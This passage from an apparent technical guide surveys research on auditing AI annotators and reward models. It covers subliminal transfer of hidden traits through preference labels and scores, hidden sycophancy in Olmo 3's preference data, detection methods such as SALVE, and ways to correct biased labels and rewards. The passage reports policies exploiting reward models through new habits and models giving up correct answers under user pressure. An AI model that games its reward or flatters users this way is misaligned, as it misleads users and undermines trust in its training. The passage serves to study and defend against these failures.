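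A student that doesn't change is poor evidence that the data carries no hidden trait. Hu and colleagues recovered the teacher's preference from data that had barely affected a Llama student. When they trained only the part of the model that converts tokens into vectors, the same kind of data transferred the preference.

### Whether labels alone can carry a trait

In these experiments, the teacher wrote the training text. An AI annotator usually only chooses between responses that another model wrote, which conveys much less information. *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels* (Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues, 2026) tested whether these choices are enough to pass on a trait.

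They used two copies of Qwen2.5-7B, one as the policy and the other as the annotator. The policy had no special instructions and wrote five continuations of each number sequence. The researchers then calculated how much an instruction to love a certain animal changed the annotator's probability of writing each continuation:

score = log P(continuation | told to love the animal) − log P(continuation | neutral prompt).

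The highest-scoring continuation became the preferred response and the lowest-scoring became the rejected response. The researchers trained the policy on up to 30,000 of these pairs with DPO. They then asked it 50 versions of a multiple-choice question about its favorite animal.

One control policy was trained on labels from an annotator with no favorite animal, and another on the original pairs with the preferred and rejected responses swapped. The swapped pairs contain the same text as the originals, so a consistent difference between the policies trained on the original and swapped pairs must come from the labels. The table shows how each policy's preference for the target animal changed relative to the neutral control, and how often the policy with the original labels favored the animal more than the one with swapped labels.

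| Target animal | Original labels | Swapped labels | Difference | Questions where original labels gave the stronger preference |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Cat | +5.47 | −7.87 | 13.34 | 82% |
| Lion | +9.51 | −3.73 | 13.24 | 96% |
| Panda | +0.29 | −1.07 | 1.36 | 52% |

For cats and lions, the original labels raised the preference and the swapped labels lowered it, as expected if the labels carried the trait. For pandas, the labels had almost no effect. Magistrali and colleagues suggest that the result may depend on how much the annotator already liked the animal, but they did not test this.

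The researchers also ran a second round, in which the annotator ranked new continuations written by the trained policies. The traits strengthened when the policy learned by imitating the preferred continuations, though this method had much smaller effects overall. With DPO, the difference shrank for all three animals, falling from 13.34 to 8.24 for cats, although the abstract reports that the traits strengthen over repeated rounds.

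In a test closer to how AI annotators usually work, the annotator saw two continuations and chose the one that better reflected its "inner preferences." When its favorite animal came only from its prompt, there was no sign of transfer in the expected direction. The original labels gave the stronger preference on 0% of questions for cats, 12% for lions and 34% for pandas.

With no transfer, those figures should average about 50%. Their difference from 50% could be due to chance rather than a reverse effect, because the 50 questions are variations of one question, and a random difference between two training runs could shift all the answers together. The reported margins of error don't include this source of variation, so the 96% for lions is also less certain than it appears.

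### When the policy sees only scores

In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Choi (2026) studied a setting with no fixed set of pairs and repeated each training run with different random seeds. They used GRPO to train small Llama and Qwen policies (1 billion and 1.7 billion parameters). For each prompt, the policy wrote eight lists of invented syllables or numbers, and the annotator scored each list. Training then made the lists that scored above the average of the eight more likely. A filter kept the animals' names out of the lists.

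The annotator was another copy of the policy's starting model, given a preference for one animal through either its prompt or fine-tuning. It scored each list by the log-probability that it would have written that list itself. Unlike in the DPO experiment, the researchers did not subtract a neutral annotator's score.

Training can change a policy's answers about animals for reasons unrelated to the annotator's favorite. Kim and Choi therefore trained policies in pairs with the same starting weights and prompts. In one pair, for example, one annotator loved sloths and the other loved lemurs. Let B be the policy's log-probability of the word "sloth" minus that of "lemur," averaged over 40 test items. The measure of transfer is

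S = ½ × (change in B with the sloth annotator − change in B with the lemur annotator).

Changes that occur in both runs cancel out. This cancellation was essential because the shared changes varied 1.4 to 8.5 times as much as the trait signal.

The researchers tested 48 settings, combining two policies, two ways of giving the annotator a preference, two kinds of list and six pairs of animals. They excluded two settings because the policy wrote too few valid lists, and trained 8 to 28 pairs of policies in each of the other 46. They detected transfer in 17 settings at a 5% false-discovery rate, meaning about 5% of such findings should be false. All 17 shifts were toward the annotator's favorite animal. In the other 29 settings, the effect may be absent or too small to detect.

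The shifts were small. S was typically about 0.035, which changes the ratio of the two names' probabilities by about 7%. If one policy gave the names equal probability, the other would split them about 52 to 48. When the researchers sampled answers in 12 settings, the choice of animal moved with the annotator's preference in two of them, by less than one percentage point from the pair's average. Neither result was significant after correcting for the number of tests.

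### Four stages at which transfer can fail

Kim and Choi divide the process into emission, absorption, transfer and behavior. They found emission, meaning that the annotator's trait affects its scores, in 45 of the 46 settings. Annotators tended to favor syllables that shared letters with their animal's name, and they preferred larger or smaller numbers depending on the animal. Much of the number preference remained when the annotator was told that it hated the animal, so much of the effect seems to come from mentioning the animal, whatever the annotator's attitude toward it.

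Absorption means that the lists the annotator favors are ones that push the policy toward the trait. For a single training step,

change in B ≈ η × Σ A(c) × k(c),

where η is the learning rate and A(c) is the score of list c relative to its group. The last term, k(c), is how much more likely the policy becomes to write list c when its preference shifts slightly toward sloths. If the sloth annotator gives extra credit to lists with a positive k, training on those lists moves the policy toward sloths. If the extra credit is unrelated to k, the policy hardly moves. Across 35 settings, this alignment before training had a correlation of 0.49 with the final transfer, so it is a useful but rough predictor.

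In the transfer stage, these small pushes add up over 80 training steps. The alignment can weaken or reverse because the policy keeps writing new lists. In two settings, the researchers tested what caused the effect by replacing both annotators' scores with their average. The policies still changed about as much overall, but the transfer disappeared.

The last stage is behavior, or whether the shift affects what the policy says. A policy can become more likely to write "sloth" in the middle of a test sentence without becoming more likely to begin an answer with "Sloth." This is one reason a measurable preference often had no effect on sampled answers.

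Absorption also helps explain why the choice of annotator matters. When the annotator came from the other model family, its trait still affected its scores, but it favored different lists. The researchers did not establish transfer in any of the 46 settings. They also found none in 16 tests with 8-billion-parameter annotators, half of which came from the policy's own family.

### Rude, harsh and persuasive annotators

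Kim and Choi then replaced the animals with dispositions that a developer would want to avoid. In the prompts, they told one annotator that it loved being rude, harsh or persuasive, and the paired annotator that it loved being polite, gentle or neutral. The policies still wrote only syllables or numbers. The table shows the average shift at the end of training divided by its standard deviation across 40 pairs of runs. Positive values are shifts toward the rude, harsh or persuasive annotator, and bold values are statistically significant.

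| Disposition | Llama, syllables | Llama, numbers | Qwen, syllables | Qwen, numbers |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Rude | −0.06 | −0.01 | +0.20 | **−0.57** |
| Harsh | +0.07 | +0.10 | **+0.95** | **+0.62** |
| Persuasive | +0.10 | **+0.51** | **+0.42** | **−0.41** |

Four of the six significant shifts were toward the annotator's disposition, and two were away from it. Alignment before training predicted part of this pattern. The three settings with the weakest alignment showed no transfer, and the other nine initially shifted in the predicted direction, although two later reversed. The Qwen policy trained on syllables also moved toward rudeness partway through training, but the shift was no longer significant by the end.

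These numbers measure how consistent the shifts were, not how large. In three Qwen settings, the policy's implied choice between the two dispositions moved toward the annotator's by at most one percentage point. The test also measured how policies describe themselves, using questions such as "What is your style when you reply?" A policy that becomes slightly more likely to call itself harsh may not treat users more harshly.

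Together, the two studies show that an annotator's choices or scores can carry a trait that has nothing to do with the text. They don't show that this is common in practice. The policies were small, the annotators scored text by its likelihood, and transfer was clearest when the policy and the annotator came from the same model. The closest practical case is a developer who uses a model to label its own outputs.

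### Hidden sycophancy in a real dataset

Preference data that developers have actually used shows evidence of a larger hidden effect. Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, tested Olmo 3 at each stage of its training. They asked factual questions that the model answered correctly, then had the user object, for example by saying "That's wrong! Try again." The model switched to a wrong answer 12% of the time before preference training and 32% of the time afterward.

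The preference pairs did not visibly reward sycophancy. An AI grader found that 5.9% of the preferred responses agreed with a position the user had taken, compared with 6.4% of the rejected ones. When only one of the two responses endorsed a user's false claim, it was preferred 10.6% of the time. Someone auditing the visible attributes would therefore conclude that the labels discouraged sycophancy.

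Blank and colleagues traced most of the increase to the pairs in Olmo's data that no annotator had judged. Qwen3-32B wrote every preferred response in these pairs, and Qwen3-0.6B wrote every rejected one. The larger model gave in to objections 22.5 times as often as the smaller one. Training on these pairs alone raised the rate to 35%, while training on them with the labels reversed lowered it to 0.6%. Across 15 pairs of response-writing models, the log ratio of the two models' sycophancy rates explained 76% of the variation in the trained model's rate. Larger models were usually more sycophantic, though, so the ratio may partly reflect other differences between strong and weak models.

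Removing the 60,000 pairs that a detection method linked most closely to sycophancy did not reduce the effect. A random sample of 75,000 pairs was enough to reproduce it, so the effect did not come from a few bad examples.

An auditor who excludes these unjudged pairs when inferring the annotator's values should still include them when testing the trained model, because the model learns from them. An annotator that doesn't favor sycophancy itself could also cause a similar problem if it usually prefers responses from stronger models and those models give in more easily. Its labels would then favor the more sycophantic models. This may be why the pairs that GPT-4.1 judged also raised Olmo's rate, though by less than half as much as the full dataset.

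A small experiment with human labels found no hidden transfer. The researchers trained four copies of a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters, one each on labels from PRISM participants in the United States, the United Kingdom, Chile and Mexico. Each copy learned from about 600 pairs, taken from conversations with no assigned political or social topic. The researchers compared the models' answers to international survey questions with those of people in each country. No model's answers were reliably closer to those of the country whose labels it had learned from. The US and UK models differed slightly in punctuation and vocabulary, but a classifier could not reliably tell their writing apart.

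This null result is only weak evidence against subliminal transfer, because the experiment used a tiny model and far fewer pairs than the DPO study with animals. The mechanism that seems to matter most for AI annotators also may not apply to people, who don't share a starting model with the policy.

### What could detect a hidden trait

One approach, SALVE by Hu and colleagues, searches the data for a hidden instruction before training. It looks for a system prompt that makes the model's own probabilities fit the data. It first adjusts a set of vectors in place of the prompt, then asks the model to put those vectors into words, and keeps the wording that fits best. On the number sequences, 18 of 20 recovered prompts named the teacher's favorite animal. When GPT-5.4-mini proposed prompts after seeing examples and the scores of earlier attempts, it never named the animal.

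SALVE also works on some preference pairs. The researchers selected 25,000 pairs from a pool of 740,000 by how much telling a small model to be sycophantic increased its preference for the chosen response. Earlier work had found that pairs selected this way look unrelated to the instruction. DPO on the selected pairs made all five tested models more sycophantic, including four unrelated to the one used for selection, so using a different model doesn't always prevent transfer. A second set of pairs, selected for malice, had a similar effect.

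For almost all the models, at least one of three SALVE searches produced a prompt that pointed to the hidden trait. One recovered prompt for sycophancy included "Just follow the directions and stop being so doubtful." Random pairs almost always led to generic prompts. However, the researchers tested only datasets built to contain a trait, and a single prompt may describe only the strongest effect in a more varied dataset.

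One detection method's failure to find a trait is weak evidence that the trait is absent. Madl trained student models on a sycophantic teacher's outputs but excluded from the training signal any words that indicated agreement or correction. The students still acquired about 63% of the teacher's sycophancy, and four different audits missed it. Madl detected it only by measuring the students' sycophancy directly.

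An auditor can get an early warning by having two versions of an annotator score the same responses, for example with and without a suspected instruction, and checking whether their scores differ more than scores from repeated runs of one version. An earlier version of the same annotator is a better comparison than an unrelated model, whose scores would differ for many harmless reasons.

A difference in scores is only a reason to investigate further, since Kim and Choi found emission in nearly every setting but established transfer in fewer than half. With access to the policy's weights, the auditor can also check whether the favored responses would push the policy toward the trait. Kim and Choi suggest running this check before training, using a list of named dispositions and their opposites. It would miss any trait not on the list.

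The most direct test is to train policies on different annotators' labels for the same pairs, as in the previous section, and to add a policy trained on swapped labels. The auditor should then test behaviors unrelated to the training prompts, such as whether the policy abandons a correct answer under pressure. To detect an average shift of d standard deviations with 80% power, the auditor needs about (2.8/d)² pairs of runs, which is 31 pairs for a shift of 0.5 and 196 for 0.2. The tests should use both the system prompt from training and the one planned for deployment, because the preference for wolves nearly vanished when the prompt changed.

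## Correcting the labels or the reward after an audit

A developer can correct an unwanted preference in the labels, the annotator or the reward. Which one to correct depends on where the preference comes from and how the developer trains the policy. New labels may not remove a preference that a reward model inherited from its base model, and a penalty in the reward has no effect if the developer trains directly on the labels with DPO.

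### Relabeling or dropping pairs

The most direct remedy is to reverse the labels on the pairs that the unwanted feature decided. Movva and colleagues tried this on Chatbot Arena, where human voters had often rejected correct refusals of harmful requests. They swapped the preferred and rejected responses in the pairs where this feature was strongest, then trained a small reward model on the result. On the safety questions in RewardBench 2, a test for reward models, accuracy rose from 8.9% with the original labels to 46.2% after 1,000 swaps, compared with 25% for guessing. Accuracy on the other parts of the test, including mathematics and instruction following, stayed within the original model's margin of error.

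Even after the swaps, the reward model got more than half of the safety questions wrong. The researchers also did not train a policy with it, so they did not test whether a policy would start to refuse harmless requests. An auditor who relabels refusals should test for that.

Dropping a pair is safer than swapping its label when neither response is good, but correcting the bias this way takes more changes. Suppose an annotator picks the response with more praise in 600 of 1,000 otherwise equal pairs. Swapping 100 of those 600 labels brings the rate to 50%, as does dropping 200 of the 600 pairs. Swapping all 600 would teach the model to avoid praise. The target should be the rate in trusted labels for the same pairs, which may not be 50%.

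Automatic filters can also discard good data. *First-Order In-Context Shapley* (2026) compared ways to clean HH-RLHF. A statistical filter alone deleted 8,344 pairs, but a second check found nothing wrong with 4,969 of them. With that check, the researchers swapped 2,890 labels and deleted only 974 pairs, all with two faulty responses. Cleaning the data improved the trained models' accuracy on held-out preferences by at most about 0.6 percentage points. Most of that gain came from the filter alone, so the second check matters mainly when the pairs the filter would delete contain rare evidence the developer wants to keep.

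Neither remedy works well when the cause is spread across the whole dataset. With Olmo, for example, removing the pairs most closely linked to sycophancy did not help. In such a case, the developer has to change which models write the responses.

### Refitting the annotator's weights

If an annotator judges individual attributes well but weights them wrongly, the developer can keep the judgments and replace the weights. Cao and colleagues fitted the same kind of regression as in their audit to each dataset's reference labels instead of the annotator's choices. On held-out pairs, average agreement with the reference labels rose from 66.48% to 71.97%, and all 21 annotators improved. Part of the gain came from RM-Bench, a dataset whose clear differences in style make its labels easy to predict. Without it, the average gain was 3.99 points.

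They also compared refitting with fine-tuning the annotator on the same labels. The table shows agreement with the reference labels, with either 256 training labels from each of the 17 sources or all available training labels.

| Annotator | Unchanged | Fine-tuned, 256 | Refitted, 256 | Fine-tuned, all | Refitted, all |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 63.8% | 65.7% | 67.8% | 72.9% | 69.5% |
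| Qwen3.5-9B | 66.7% | 66.4% | 70.8% | 73.5% | 71.6% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 70.8% | 71.0% | 72.5% | 75.7% | 74.3% |
| Llama-4-Scout | 66.9% | 64.8% | 70.2% | 68.5% | 72.0% |

Refitting did better than fine-tuning on all four models with 256 labels per source (4,352 in total). With all the labels, fine-tuning did better on the three Qwen models, probably because it can also change how a model judges the attributes. Refitting can't change those judgments, so it can't correct an annotator that mistakes false statements for true ones.

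Refitting takes little compute to train but requires more model calls for each new label. An annotator that judges six attributes in both orders needs 12 calls per pair instead of one, and judging all 87 attributes would take 174. The result also depends on the reference labels, some of which came from AI annotators. The preferred responses tended to be more verbose in one dataset and less verbose in another, so refitting to either would copy its preference.

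### Rewriting the instructions or adding annotators

Rewriting the constitution takes less work, but its effect on the weights is hard to predict, because a prompt can name criteria without controlling how much each one counts. Cao and colleagues added the six attributes with the largest target weights to the annotator's prompt as criteria. When they refitted the weights on the same six attributes, agreement rose for three of the four models and fell by only 0.07 points for the fourth. With Qwen3.5-4B, the new prompt improved agreement but moved the fitted weights further from the target.

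Rewriting a principle makes most sense when the audit found that it can reasonably be read in two ways. After the rewrite, the developer can have the annotator relabel a few hundred pairs and refit its weights before paying for a full set of labels.

Taking the majority vote of several unrelated annotators can dilute a preference that only one of them has. Suppose one annotator picks the more flattering of two otherwise equal responses 80% of the time, and two others are indifferent. If their votes are independent, the majority picks flattery 65% of the time. But if all three pick it 60% of the time, the majority also picks it about 65% of the time, which is more often than any of them alone. A panel is therefore better suited to correcting self-preference and other biases peculiar to one model than to correcting flattery, which all three AI annotators tested by Bharadwaj and colleagues strongly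 favored.

### Penalties and sign constraints

A reward built from named attributes allows a more targeted correction. To correct the positive weight on sycophancy in Gemma's fitted reward, Gaebler and colleagues changed the reward to

new reward = old reward − k × s × (sycophancy score + overcorrection score),

where k sets the strength of the penalty and s is the standard deviation of the old reward across the candidate responses. Including the overcorrection score keeps the policy from escaping the penalty by contradicting everyone.

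As in the gender experiment, the policies learned to imitate the responses that the reward ranked highest. The researchers then had each policy rate the same text for a user who liked it and for one who disliked it. Stronger penalties substantially reduced the gap between the two ratings for all three models. Training used only poems and mathematical solutions, but the gap also shrank for written arguments. At the stronger settings, it was smaller than in the comparison models.

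Some of the gap remained even at the strongest penalty, which prioritized low sycophancy scores over everything else. Gaebler and colleagues attribute this partly to scoring errors, because a sycophantic response with a low sycophancy score isn't penalized as it should be. They suggest averaging several scores for each response. Because the policies learned from a fixed set of candidate responses, the experiment doesn't show whether a policy trained with reinforcement learning would find responses that the scorer misjudges.

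A sign constraint is a milder correction. The developer refits all the weights but requires those on desirable behaviors to be zero or higher and those on undesirable behaviors to be zero or lower. Sycophancy then can't receive a positive weight, but its weight may be exactly zero, which leaves it unpenalized. The weights on attributes that often accompany sycophancy, such as warmth, may also come to reflect part of the old preference for it. Gaebler and colleagues found broadly similar results with and without the constraints.

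### Editing or retraining a reward model

Most reward models have no named weights to change. BiasReducer, a method by Liu and colleagues, edits such a model without retraining it. The model turns a response into a vector h, then computes the reward as w·h plus a constant. BiasReducer uses natural differences between responses and deliberate rewrites to find a direction C in which h varies with an attribute such as length. It then replaces w with

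w − λ × [(w·C) / (C·C)] × C.

When λ is 1, the edit removes all of the reward's direct dependence on that direction. BiasReducer sets λ separately for each attribute and limits how much the edit may reduce accuracy on ordinary preference pairs. For a new dataset, it selects the attributes that most affect the reward and can combine several edits.

Across five reward models, the combined edits raised average accuracy from 52.5% to 60.8% on RM-Bench-Hard, from 32.8% to 50.8% on the researchers' own test of conflicts between style and human preference, and from 67.0% to 73.9% on JudgeBiasBench. The better of two retraining methods gained only 4 to 5 points on each. Liu and colleagues also trained two policies by reinforcement learning with one of the reward models, before and after editing. Claude Sonnet 5 scored the responses:

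| Policy | Reward model | Words | Verbosity | Sycophancy | Quality (1–10) |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen3-4B | Before training | 274 | 0.53 | 0.06 | 4.24 |
| | Original | 331 | 0.74 | 0.08 | 4.29 |
| | Edited | 285 | 0.58 | 0.04 | 4.53 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Before training | 301 | 0.66 | 0.06 | 3.85 |
| | Original | 318 | 0.70 | 0.11 | 4.02 |
| | Edited | 291 | 0.55 | 0.03 | 4.01 |

The edits prevented most of the added verbosity and all of the added sycophancy without lowering quality. However, BiasReducer selects attributes by their influence on the reward, without checking whether that influence is justified. If longer answers in a dataset are better because they are more complete, the method may still reduce the reward for length. An auditor should restrict it to attributes the audit found to be overvalued.

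Retraining on altered pairs needs more data but works without access to a reward model's internal vectors. Bharadwaj and colleagues took training pairs in which neither response showed a given bias, such as vagueness. They had GPT-4o add the bias to the rejected response, left the preferred response unchanged, and fine-tuned the reward models on a mix of these pairs and ordinary ones. The models' average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and their scores on RewardBench, a general test, hardly changed.

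The average combines decreases and increases in disagreement. Disagreement fell by 22.8 percentage points for vagueness, 17.1 for jargon and 3.4 for length, but it rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for structure and from 40.6% to 44.4% for sycophancy. The reward models had not favored either structure or sycophancy more than people did, so the new pairs made them favor these features too little. An auditor should first measure how much more the reward model favors a feature than people do, and could balance the altered pairs with others in which the better response has the feature.

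The rewriting can also go wrong, so *RewardExplainer* (2026) has a judge check each altered pair. It keeps a pair only if the rewritten response shows the bias, the other response does not, and the preferred response is still better in substance.

### How a correction misfires

A correction for length can remove content that users need. *CoLD* (2025) found that in mathematical reasoning, a length penalty alone shortened solutions without making them more accurate, and could lower accuracy, perhaps because it removed useful steps. But *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) reports that policies trained with length-corrected reward models kept their reasoning ability and knowledge.

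Suppressing one feature can also make a policy rely more on another. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, trained Llama-3.2-3B by reinforcement learning with and without a length penalty, using four random seeds for each setting. The strongest penalty cut the average response from 204 tokens to 170 and left scores on a multiple-choice knowledge test unchanged. But accuracy on TriviaQA's open-ended factual questions fell from 56% to 41%, while the policy's average stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84. Training without the penalty caused neither change.

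Lamparth and colleagues explain that a length penalty discourages hedges and that reward models favor the confident wording that remains. Some of the lost accuracy may also be due to shorter answers leaving less room for reasoning. A developer who checked only length would have considered the correction a success.

They also proved that no test on a fixed set of responses can reliably detect this kind of failure. A successful correction, a shift to another bias and an overcorrection can all give identical results on such a set, even if the tester knows the true quality of every response. The policy may start from a different mix of responses than the set contains, and training can then move it toward responses that the set barely covers. None of the 30 published corrections they reviewed came with enough evidence to rule out a shift.

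After a correction, measuring the targeted bias across all responses can hide a bias that remains among responses to the same prompt. Lamparth and colleagues applied a published length correction to five reward models, and the average correlation between length and reward across all responses fell from 0.316 to 0.037. But among responses to the same prompt, the four strongest models now gave higher rewards to shorter answers, and for three of them the correlation was stronger than before the correction. Auditors should measure the correlation among responses to the same prompt, because reinforcement learning often compares those responses.

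Lamparth and colleagues recommend running best-of-N selection or a short training run with the corrected reward, starting from at least two unrelated models. The auditor should track length, confidence and sycophancy as well as correctness. The spread of the rewards also matters. Halving every reward has the same effect on the best policy as doubling β, so a correction that shrinks the rewards may appear to reduce a bias only because the policy learned less.

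New faults can appear after the known ones have been addressed. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, trained a policy to act as a counselor and listed 20 habits that its reward model encouraged, such as asking several questions at once. They added about 15,000 pairs that rejected these habits to the original 30,000 and retrained the reward model. A new policy still learned to exploit the retrained model, mostly through different habits. The two reward models were almost equally accurate on test pairs (78.5% and 78.6%), so test accuracy did not reveal the problem.

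Baldo and colleagues had more success with penalties that they updated during training. Every five steps, a language model read 32 of the policy's responses and could propose a penalty for a habit that the reward model seemed to reward. Another model checked every response for the listed habits. Late in training, the policy trained with these penalties averaged 3.84 on a counseling benchmark, compared with 3.39 for the policy trained with the reward model alone. The method adds a check to every response and can catch a habit only after it appears.

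### Whose priorities the correction follows

A correction can also replace the annotator's values with the auditor's. Relabeling 1,000 refusals reflects a judgment that safety should outweigh what the voters wanted. That judgment is easy to defend for dangerous requests, but Arena voters also disliked responses that avoided sexual roleplay, and reasonable developers disagree about that. Gaebler and colleagues didn't constrain the signs of the weights on left-leaning and right-leaning arguments. They note that a readable reward makes such choices visible without resolving them.

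The developer should therefore set the target before the auditor tries different corrections, and say who chose that target. Keeping the original labels alongside the changed ones lets others check or reverse the decision. The table lists suggested starting points.

| Audit finding | First remedy | Check to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| An identifiable group of pairs rewards harmful answers | Read a sample, then relabel or drop them | Harmful answers and needless refusals by the trained policy |
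| The annotator judges attributes well but weighs them badly | Refit the weights to trusted labels | Agreement with held-out trusted labels |
| A principle supports two readings | Rewrite it and relabel a sample | Choices on pairs where the readings differ |
| The annotator favors its own writing | Use unrelated annotators | Errors for and against its own responses |
| The reward model favors length or jargon more than people do | Edit it or retrain it on altered pairs | Excess over people, plus the policy's accuracy and confidence |
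| A reward with named attributes pays for sycophancy | Penalize sycophancy and overcorrection | Ratings of the same text for users with opposite views |
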